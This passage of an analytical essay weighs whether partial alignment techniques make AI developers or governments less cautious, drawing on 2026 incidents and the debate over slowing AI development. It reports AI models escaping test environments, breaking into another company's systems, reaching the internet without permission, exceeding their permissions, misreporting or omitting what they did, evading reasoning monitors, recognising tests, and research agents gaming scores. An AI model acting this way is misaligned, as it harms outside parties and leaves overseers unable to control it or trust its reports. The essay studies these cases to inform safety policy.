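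On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while proposals from six experienced human researchers closed 20% on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the 28 people in the study had at most eight hours each and could not revise an idea after seeing how it did. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points, and they make a better argument about cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the processors.

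The researchers confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating.

In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap within about 60 hours, using about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The result is less impressive than it looks because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the score on Petri, which was also the final test. Petri had been an independent check in the experiments with small models.

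### Whether the fixes reached any causes

On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which makes the better of two answers more likely. The agents were not looking for causes, and these methods replace bad behaviour with good without requiring anyone to know why the model behaved badly.

The methods also worked on the hidden benchmark and in Petri's conversations, where a method that had merely taught the model to pass certain tests would probably have failed. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise for a single benchmark, the results did not generalise, which suggests that these methods generalised because the tests were varied. The simplest form of Collman's worry, that a fix works only on the examples that inspired it, did not come true here.

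A deeper form of this objection still stands. If a model's sycophancy and deception both come from a general tendency to say whatever earns approval, training could suppress both and leave the tendency to appear in another behaviour that has no benchmark. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their own work, noting that the agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. They also did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies use to make models more capable.

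Fixes can also interfere with one another. Because of results like Africa and Mani's, Sonnet 5 had to work on all ten failures at once, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them. This rule protects only against side effects that are among the ten failures.

Anthropic's researchers have become more careful about how they describe the result. They first published it as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. They chose such failures partly because of a warning in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues think that even without sabotage by an AI, automated research could produce convincing results with errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, because much alignment work is hard to check.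 A developer would then fail to align its next model while believing that it had succeeded. Collman had predicted the same outcome for debate, which some of these researchers, including its co-inventor Geoffrey Irving, helped develop.

The study's findings also change which work is most useful for human researchers. If agents can reduce a legible problem with good benchmarks for about a thousand dollars, another person working on it adds little. Building a benchmark for a problem that lacks one adds much more, because agents might then make progress on it within two days. But a company's leaders might then see the new problem and its apparent solution in the same week, leaving them very little time to become worried.

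### When OpenAI held back

When Dai published his argument in November 2025, people mostly had to debate the halt assumption without real cases. OpenAI has since provided several.

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). That run went ahead on 28 August.

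On 20 September a research model in training gained limited access to the internet, which it was not supposed to have. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. The company then stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and using them with tools. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, so the pause lasted 11 days.

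Both pauses concerned training, whereas Dai's assumption is about deployment. A better test is OpenAI's cancellation of the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September. In internal tests the model had sometimes gone ahead without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Yet according to the Russian-language InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), the model wrote better than earlier ones and needed less help with long tasks.

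Here a company recognised an alignment problem in its own tests, before the model reached any customer, and cancelled a planned release. Commenters who told Dai that nobody in charge would ever do this were too pessimistic.

OpenAI, however, planned to study the root causes of the faults while training new models from the same base, rather than wait for a complete solution. It later released GPT-6.2 Astra. The model's system card, the developer's report on its safety tests, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 did about as well on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI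 released it with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

GPT-6.1 failed partly because it gave users a false account of its actions. Leaving out obstacles is a related but perhaps milder fault, and GPT-6.2 may well have improved on the cancelled model. OpenAI's leaders seem to limit how bad a problem can be, rather than require that somebody solve it first.

### When leaders went ahead

A commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* cited a Pentagon contract as a reason to doubt that leaders would stop for a problem everybody could see. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". About a week later the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

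The Pentagon's contract with xAI after Grok's posts is weaker evidence than it first appears. The Pentagon announced contracts of the same size with Anthropic and Google at the same time, so officials had probably settled on the programme before the posts appeared. xAI had also removed the posts and said it had fixed the fault. Officials may have seen the episode as a past embarrassment, and few people would have expected those posts to lead to a catastrophe. The case does show that a very public alignment failure need not interrupt a purchase.

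In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic was not responding to a specific fault in a model, so the change is evidence about what a company is willing to promise rather than how it acts when it finds a problem. The change still counts against Dai's assumption, because it makes stopping depend on what rivals do as well as on whether the problem is solved.

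OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra is a more direct case. The company had warned that the model could in some situations evade human oversight, as the Romanian news agency Mediafax noted in *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. It was also the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model, but limited what ordinary users could do with those abilities.

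| What people found or fixed | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | The Pentagon | A contract worth up to $200 million about a week later |
| No specific fault; a review of safety policy, February 2026 | Anthropic | The company dropped its pledge to pause |
| Models broke into outside systems, July 2026 | OpenAI | A two-week pause in some training, then tighter isolation |
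| GPT-6 Astra's Critical cyber rating and ability to evade some oversight | OpenAI | Release in September 2026, with limits on cyber use |
| A research model reached the internet, September 2026 | OpenAI | An 11-day pause that ended after repairs |
| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions | OpenAI | The company cancelled the release and kept the base model |
| GPT-6.2 Astra left out obstacles and sometimes evaded monitoring | OpenAI | Release, with stronger safeguards |

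### Why these cases are hard to interpret

The pauses in August and September followed containment failures, the first of which had damaged another company. OpenAI's leaders may have been as worried about lawsuits, regulators and customers as about the unsolved problem. The flattering GPT-4o update also suggests that outside pressure matters, since OpenAI released it despite some testers' doubts and withdrew it only after users complained. A safety problem that nobody outside the company has noticed may influence developers much less, although GPT-6.1 Astra is an exception.

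Financial incentives could have favored either decision. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks before it cancelled GPT-6.1, so it still had a new flagship to sell, and it could reuse most of the work. Cancelling would have been harder if a rival had just taken its customers. But an assistant that acts without permission is a bad product, so the company might have cancelled the model even if its leaders had cared only about sales. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do about a dangerous fault that customers would never notice.

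Most of the information about how developers respond to problems comes from the developers themselves. If a developer finds a problem and ignores it, outsiders are unlikely to hear of it, whereas a pause can be good publicity. A list of known cases will therefore overrepresent pauses. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, names four outside organisations that would examine the company's models and safeguards from within: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their reports could help correct this bias by eventually showing how often OpenAI finds a fault and carries on.

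Five of the seven cases also involve one company within about half a year. The cases show that leaders sometimes stop, but not always. Dai's argument depends on how often leaders would stop for a serious problem that the public could not see, and the cases do not establish that.

### Safety measures as a reason to continue

Collman was concerned that a safety measure could persuade people to go ahead rather than halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows for this, since adequate safeguards let the company proceed with a model it would otherwise hold back. The company does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model with "Critical" capabilities also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends which safeguards are necessary, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the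 board oversees them.

Safety cases would make this more formal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, the day of the news about GPT-6.1, OpenAI adopted part of the idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Requiring documentation during training would at least answer one objection in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, that AI safety cases tend to justify a finished system just before its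 release.

Three days later OpenAI resumed the training it had stopped, now in an environment without live internet access. Teams of AI agents had looked for ways out of that environment and found some, and the company had fixed the weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. OpenAI said it resumed because of the testing, the fixes, and better systems for monitoring and shutdown.

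A safety improvement therefore did end a pause, as one would expect from Dai's logic. OpenAI solved the visible problem, that a model had reached the internet, but it is less clear that anybody had solved the underlying problem of why a model in training would look for a way around its restrictions. The evidence for the repairs also came largely from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, two safety organisations that had reviewed its internal systems earlier in the year, reported on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two organisations had not verified this.

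Whether the repairs raised or lowered the total risk depends on how long OpenAI would have waited without them. If it would have resumed within a few weeks anyway, the repairs made training safer and changed little else. This is the likelier case, since the pause lasted 11 days and OpenAI has strong competitors. If its leaders would have stopped for a year without better containment, the repairs took away a year in which people could have worked on the deeper problem, but nothing OpenAI has published suggests that it was considering such a long pause.

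OpenAI's later statements fit both readings. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its controls from training to release. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reported that OpenAI expects its safety-case process to slow releases but to give it more confidence in going ahead. The delay reduces risk if people use the time well, while the added confidence does so only if the evidence justifies it.

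Some of the evidence is solid. OpenAI says a new system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. In September more than two hours passed between the alert and the end of the run, although some of that time may have been spent deciding what to do, which a faster switch would not shorten. Evidence about a model's alignment is much weaker. On 3 December OpenAI acknowledged that fixed tests cover only known risks and that models can recognise a test and adjust their answers, according to the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна (*OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, 2026). It wants to combine these tests with monitoring of real use and with AI auditors that search for bad behaviour. A company that publishes the limits of its tests is less likely to be falsely reassured by them, provided the people who approve releases take those limits seriously.

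The reasons OpenAI gave for resuming training concerned isolation, monitoring and the ability to shut a model down, which would be useful whatever the model's goals. None came from debate or from a formal specification of safe behaviour. The record so far therefore includes safeguards that helped a company to proceed, but no recipe for safe AI that did. The debate safety case that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute sketched in 2025 could help in this way, because it is meant to justify letting an AI do research that people cannot fully check.

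## Whether partial solutions weaken support for stronger measures

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks. People who think alignment will take many more years want measures that only governments can provide, such as a treaty that stops every developer at once. Recipe research could make such a treaty less likely even if the research never leads a company to release a model sooner.

Suppose a government is considering a ban on training more powerful models. Its advisers report that debate between AI systems now keeps them fairly honest, so ministers require debate and drop the ban. This is an example of crowding out, because the government gives up a protection it would otherwise have adopted. It differs from risk compensation, in which people take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

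Shah wanted to keep the two apart in 2024, while Collman listed failing to push for stronger measures alongside trusting AI systems in situations unlike their training as risky acts. In the sequence Collman described, a technique lowers perceived risk, people are no longer worried enough for a stronger measure to be possible, and going without that measure is dangerous.

The label doesn't change the total risk, but it affects which evidence is relevant. The history of seat belts is of little use for studying crowding out, because hardly anyone was proposing to ban cars instead. The experiments on solar geoengineering are a closer comparison, but their results were mixed.

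### How likely the stronger measure has to be

Shah thought crowding out depended on how willing people are to make large sacrifices for safety, how much time is left to do the research and put it into practice, and how feasible the stronger measure is. He believed he was more optimistic about the first two than most safety researchers at AI companies, but he was pessimistic about feasibility. He put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research, including academic research, below 5%. He said he should probably say below 1%, but was wary of assigning such small probabilities to any claim about society.

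Collman thought these figures reasonable but objected that Shah had left out how much each measure would improve safety. He suspected that Shah expected far more from debate than Collman himself did. He thought they disagreed mainly about how necessary the stronger measures were.

A small calculation shows why that matters so much. Let q be the chance that governments adopt the stronger measure, s the chance of catastrophe if they do, and p the chance if they don't. A technique lowers p to p′. In the worst case for the technique, it destroys all support for the stronger measure, so the total risk goes from q·s + (1 − q)·p to p′. The technique then does harm if

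q > (p − p′) / (p − s)

Suppose an optimist thinks the technique lowers the risk from 30% to 24%, and a ban would lower it to 2%. The threshold is about 21%, so the technique would be worth having even if it eliminated a 5% chance of a ban. A pessimist might think the technique lowers the risk from 90% to 88%, and a ban would lower it to 10%. The threshold is then 2.5%, which lies between Shah's two figures. If the chance of a ban is 5%, the technique does net harm if it eliminates more than about half of that chance. If the chance is 1%, the technique can't do net harm by making a ban less likely.

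A complete ban is also an extreme example. Collman cared about coordination and more principled research too, which are easier to achieve than a ban but would probably reduce the risk by less. Shah declined to estimate the probability that measures such as ARC's work would succeed, because nobody had defined success precisely enough. He doubted that work on weak measures was a big reason strong ones were unlikely, although he accepted that the existence of RLHF mattered somewhat.

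Collman also gave low odds to the alternative, solving alignment with AI assistants and without a huge slowdown. He put the chance that a low-risk strategy exists at only 25%. He hesitated to put the chance that people would find and follow one as high as 10%, because that would imply a 40% chance of success if one exists. He thought researchers tend to ask whether a plan would work if people carried it out perfectly, when they should ask whether it will work in practice.

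### What officials conclude from safety research

In his most specific claim about crowding out, Collman predicted that if officials see several companies' safety teams pursuing the same method, most will conclude that the field thinks it will make AI acceptably safe. They would be unlikely to guess that the researchers consider the method inadequate but see little hope of getting anything better adopted. He therefore asked researchers who hold that view to say so loudly. His claim is plausible, since an official who cannot judge a technical paper can still see where companies assign their staff.

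There is little direct evidence on whether partial solutions weaken support for stronger measures. On 4 September 2026 the New York State Assembly (2026) published a letter from lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety. The lawmakers wrote that companies were rushing to build highly capable AI before solving alignment, and that coordinated efforts to slow the frontier were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The existence of safety teams had not convinced them that the problem was under control. But they are unlikely to be typical, since they had already written safety laws. They were also responding to a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

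Officials may be less worried for reasons unrelated to partial solutions. One anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that many politicians still seem to think talk of AI's capabilities might be marketing. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes President Trump refusing a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". Someone who doubts that AI is powerful, or who cares mainly about beating China, can oppose strong measures without having heard of debate or guaranteed safe AI.

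Collman's claim could still be true of the advisers and regulators who read technical work, who are also the people most likely to rely on it. Researchers could test the claim by giving officials a fair description of a safety method and asking how their support for a binding limit changes. They could include the method's developers' doubts in some of the descriptions to see whether Collman's advice to state such doubts loudly works.

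### The condition on which both sides agree

Shah doubted that technical work does much to weaken support for stronger measures, but granted that much of it should look net negative to anyone who expects catastrophe without very strong coordination. These views are consistent because, if the technique does not lower the risk at all, p − p′ is zero and so is the threshold. Even a tiny loss of support then makes the balance negative, though the harm may be tiny too.

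Collman came close to accepting that the condition was true. He thought that if the race went on without restraint, disaster was "overdetermined, absent miracles", and he did not think a better debate setup was likely to be one. He expected technical work in such a race to help mainly by drawing attention to near misses, so a method that hid the symptoms of deeper problems would probably make things worse.

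However, he also listed ways ordinary technical work could help even then. More reliable AI might improve how societies reason together, or at least damage it less. Safety techniques might prevent an early, foolish catastrophe, which would leave more time to change strategy. He thought these gains would only postpone the disaster unless the strategy changed, but a delay is useful to anyone trying to arrange an international agreement.

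The same condition explains why Collman would have welcomed debate research if the world had 25 years. Debate would be no better as a technique, but researchers would have time to find its failures and replace it before anyone depended on it. If a treaty gave researchers 25 years, he would therefore support much of the research he opposed.

### MIRI's case for stopping

MIRI worked on the theory of alignment for about two decades. In January 2024 it announced that such research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it made policy and public communication its priorities instead.

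Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, set out the reasons in a 2025 book. They argue that developers train AI systems without understanding what they become, and that rewarding good behaviour does not ensure that a system adopts the goals they intend. A system far more capable than people could pursue other goals in ways that make human survival impossible. Engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it. Earlier experiments would not resolve the question, because a system too weak to take over differs in an important way from one that could.

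MIRI's researchers have also drafted an international agreement to prevent the creation of superintelligence until people can develop it safely. It would mainly limit the scale of AI training, but would also restrict some research. They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and America's lead in AI, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, risk leaking secrets through inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think it is worthwhile because they consider the AI race more dangerous.

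Dai's criticism of MIRI applies here, since a recipe that merely looked successful could cost its campaign much of its support.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the pessimism behind this position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that the size of the risk from building AI depends on what developers and governments do, although people once imagined it as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful training, looking inside models, and holding a model back when something seems wrong can make the risks very small. He also expects well-built AI to help defend against AI that others build carelessly.

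This answers someone who treats the danger as fixed, but MIRI can agree that choices matter and still deny that anyone knows how to choose well enough. Mowshowitz made much the same objection in December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complaining that Amodei asserts without argument that things will go well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems. The dispute is about systems that don't exist yet, and success with today's systems is only modest evidence about them.

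Shah replies to such pessimism that better techniques help even in a race. This claim is more limited and easier to defend, because it requires only that the outcome is uncertain and that developers will use the techniques when they have them.

### What a stronger measure would need

In March 2026 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* for pursuing restraint and technical work together. He wrote that safety research takes time even if AI systems do most of it, and that anyone who opposes restraint while admitting that survival might require it is in effect planning to die in that case. But he disagreed with people who want the safety community to give up on technical progress and campaign almost exclusively for restraint.

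He also thinks people exaggerate how hard it is to cooperate. When more than a thousand employees of AI companies called for the means to slow down that July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the usual comparison to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does. Carlsmith instead imagines two countries that each face a 50% chance of extinction if they build superintelligence first, a 60% chance if their rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has good reason to rush too. If the rival holds back, however, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which may far outweigh the benefit of winning. Each country may then prefer to match the other's choice, a situation that game theorists call a stag hunt.

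Carlsmith's example can also show how a partial recipe might upset an agreement. Suppose a new technique lowers the risk from 50% to 20% when one country rushes and from 60% to 30% when both do, but leaves it at 10% when both wait. Rushing while the rival waits now adds only 10 points of risk, and a government might decide that victory is worth it. If the two countries had been holding back, the technique could raise the risk from 10% to 20% or more. If they had been racing, it would lower the risk by 30 points. The effect depends on whether the countries were holding back before the technique arrived, much as in the earlier model of a company deciding whether to deploy.

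Verification is a harder problem. Advanced chips come from very few suppliers, so governments could watch large data centres, but better algorithms are easier to develop in secret. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its computing power could catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, or speed up if AI did the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but is much less confident about decades. Collman's 25 years would be very hard to achieve this way.

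A temporary pause also requires somebody to decide when it is safe to continue. Within one country, a regulator could read each company's safety case and approve or refuse the next step. Between rivals such as the United States and China, inspectors might have to read each side's most valuable secrets, and neither side would trust the inspectors not to leak them.

Strong measures need some of the research that supposedly competes with them. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a prohibition on superintelligence. More than 50,000 people signed the call, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and broad scientific consensus that people could build superintelligence "safely and controllably". Scientists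 can't reach that consensus unless somebody develops a method and others try to break it. MIRI's draft agreement has a similar end condition. During such a prohibition, recipe research would be much less likely to do harm, because a promising result could not by itself lead a company to deploy superintelligence.

Restraint could also do harm. Carlsmith worries most that enforcing it worldwide would concentrate power in one project or one country, and that democracies might slow down while authoritarian states did not. In an earlier discussion, Shah also objected to attempts to slow AI because hardware and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime, which could make a later takeover by a misaligned AI easier, and because the burden would fall mainly on the most safety-conscious developers. If a stronger measure would leave the world in more danger than a weaker one, weakening support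 for the stronger measure does no harm.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Support for slowing down grew in 2026 among the people doing technical safety work, which provided an unusual test of whether partial solutions weaken that support. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out, and they left open whether anyone should use the tools.

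A copy of the signatures posted that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By the time Fortune (2026) covered the letter, the total had passed 1,200.

Shah signed the letter, as did Zachary Kenton, who leads Google's team on amplified oversight (another name for scalable oversight), and at least three more of their co-authors on the 2024 debate paper. Other signatories include Julian Michael and Akbir Khan, who ran earlier debate experiments; John Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT; and Amodei, one of the three people who proposed debate in 2018. The letter was for employees of AI companies, so we can't infer the views of people at ARIA or the UK AI Security Institute from their absence.

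Kenton wrote that the option to buy time would allow more progress on safety research: "Oversight is a tractable problem, but we need more research and time." He sees the recipe as a reason to slow down. Two extra years would be less useful to someone who thought oversight was hopeless, unless they hoped to extend them, and unnecessary to someone who thought it was solved. Xerxes Dotiwalla, who works on AI safety at Google, wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Collman had asked for similar public candour two years earlier.

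These signatures are evidence against the idea that working on a recipe makes researchers lose interest in stronger measures. They are weaker evidence about everyone else, because safety researchers were worried about AI to begin with. This matters because Collman was mainly concerned with what officials infer. The signatures also can't show how many people would have demanded stronger measures if safety research had looked less promising.

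The letter was also easy to support. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, saying that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it. Some signatories wanted far more. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Others were more hesitant. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good. Shah's signature is compatible with his earlier objections, since tools that cover the whole frontier would not single out the careful companies.

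In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned systems could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that includes rivals such as China.

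He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous ones would behave. By 2026 he considered them "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. As with Kenton, progress in technical research strengthened the case for slowing down.

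The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. But Trump refused, and Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The US and Chinese governments later agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

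On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It could plausibly crowd out legislation, since a politician can point to it when somebody asks for a law. Trump had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier, however, so the accord did not cause his refusal. The accord is also about management and auditing, so recipe research would not be to blame even if the accord does weaken support for legislation.

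Amodei, at least, did not treat it as enough. In his November essay he outlined a law that included risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and provisions for controlling the pace of frontier AI development. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei presented these as a minimum and opposed broad federal preemption, which would stop states from passing stricter rules.

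Even so, Amodei asked for much less than MIRI wants. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

That remark is the clearest sign in 2026 that confidence in technical work can keep an influential person from supporting a stronger measure. If Mowshowitz is right that the safety standard Anthropic encourages other companies to match is still "woefully inadequate", that confidence is doing harm. But Amodei's confidence does not rest on debate or any other single recipe, and he would still be concerned about authoritarian states if he lost it. A poor result for one technique would probably not change his mind. A discovery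 that every known way of training AI shares the same flaw might change it, and ARC's problem with the two reporters is the closest result to that so far.
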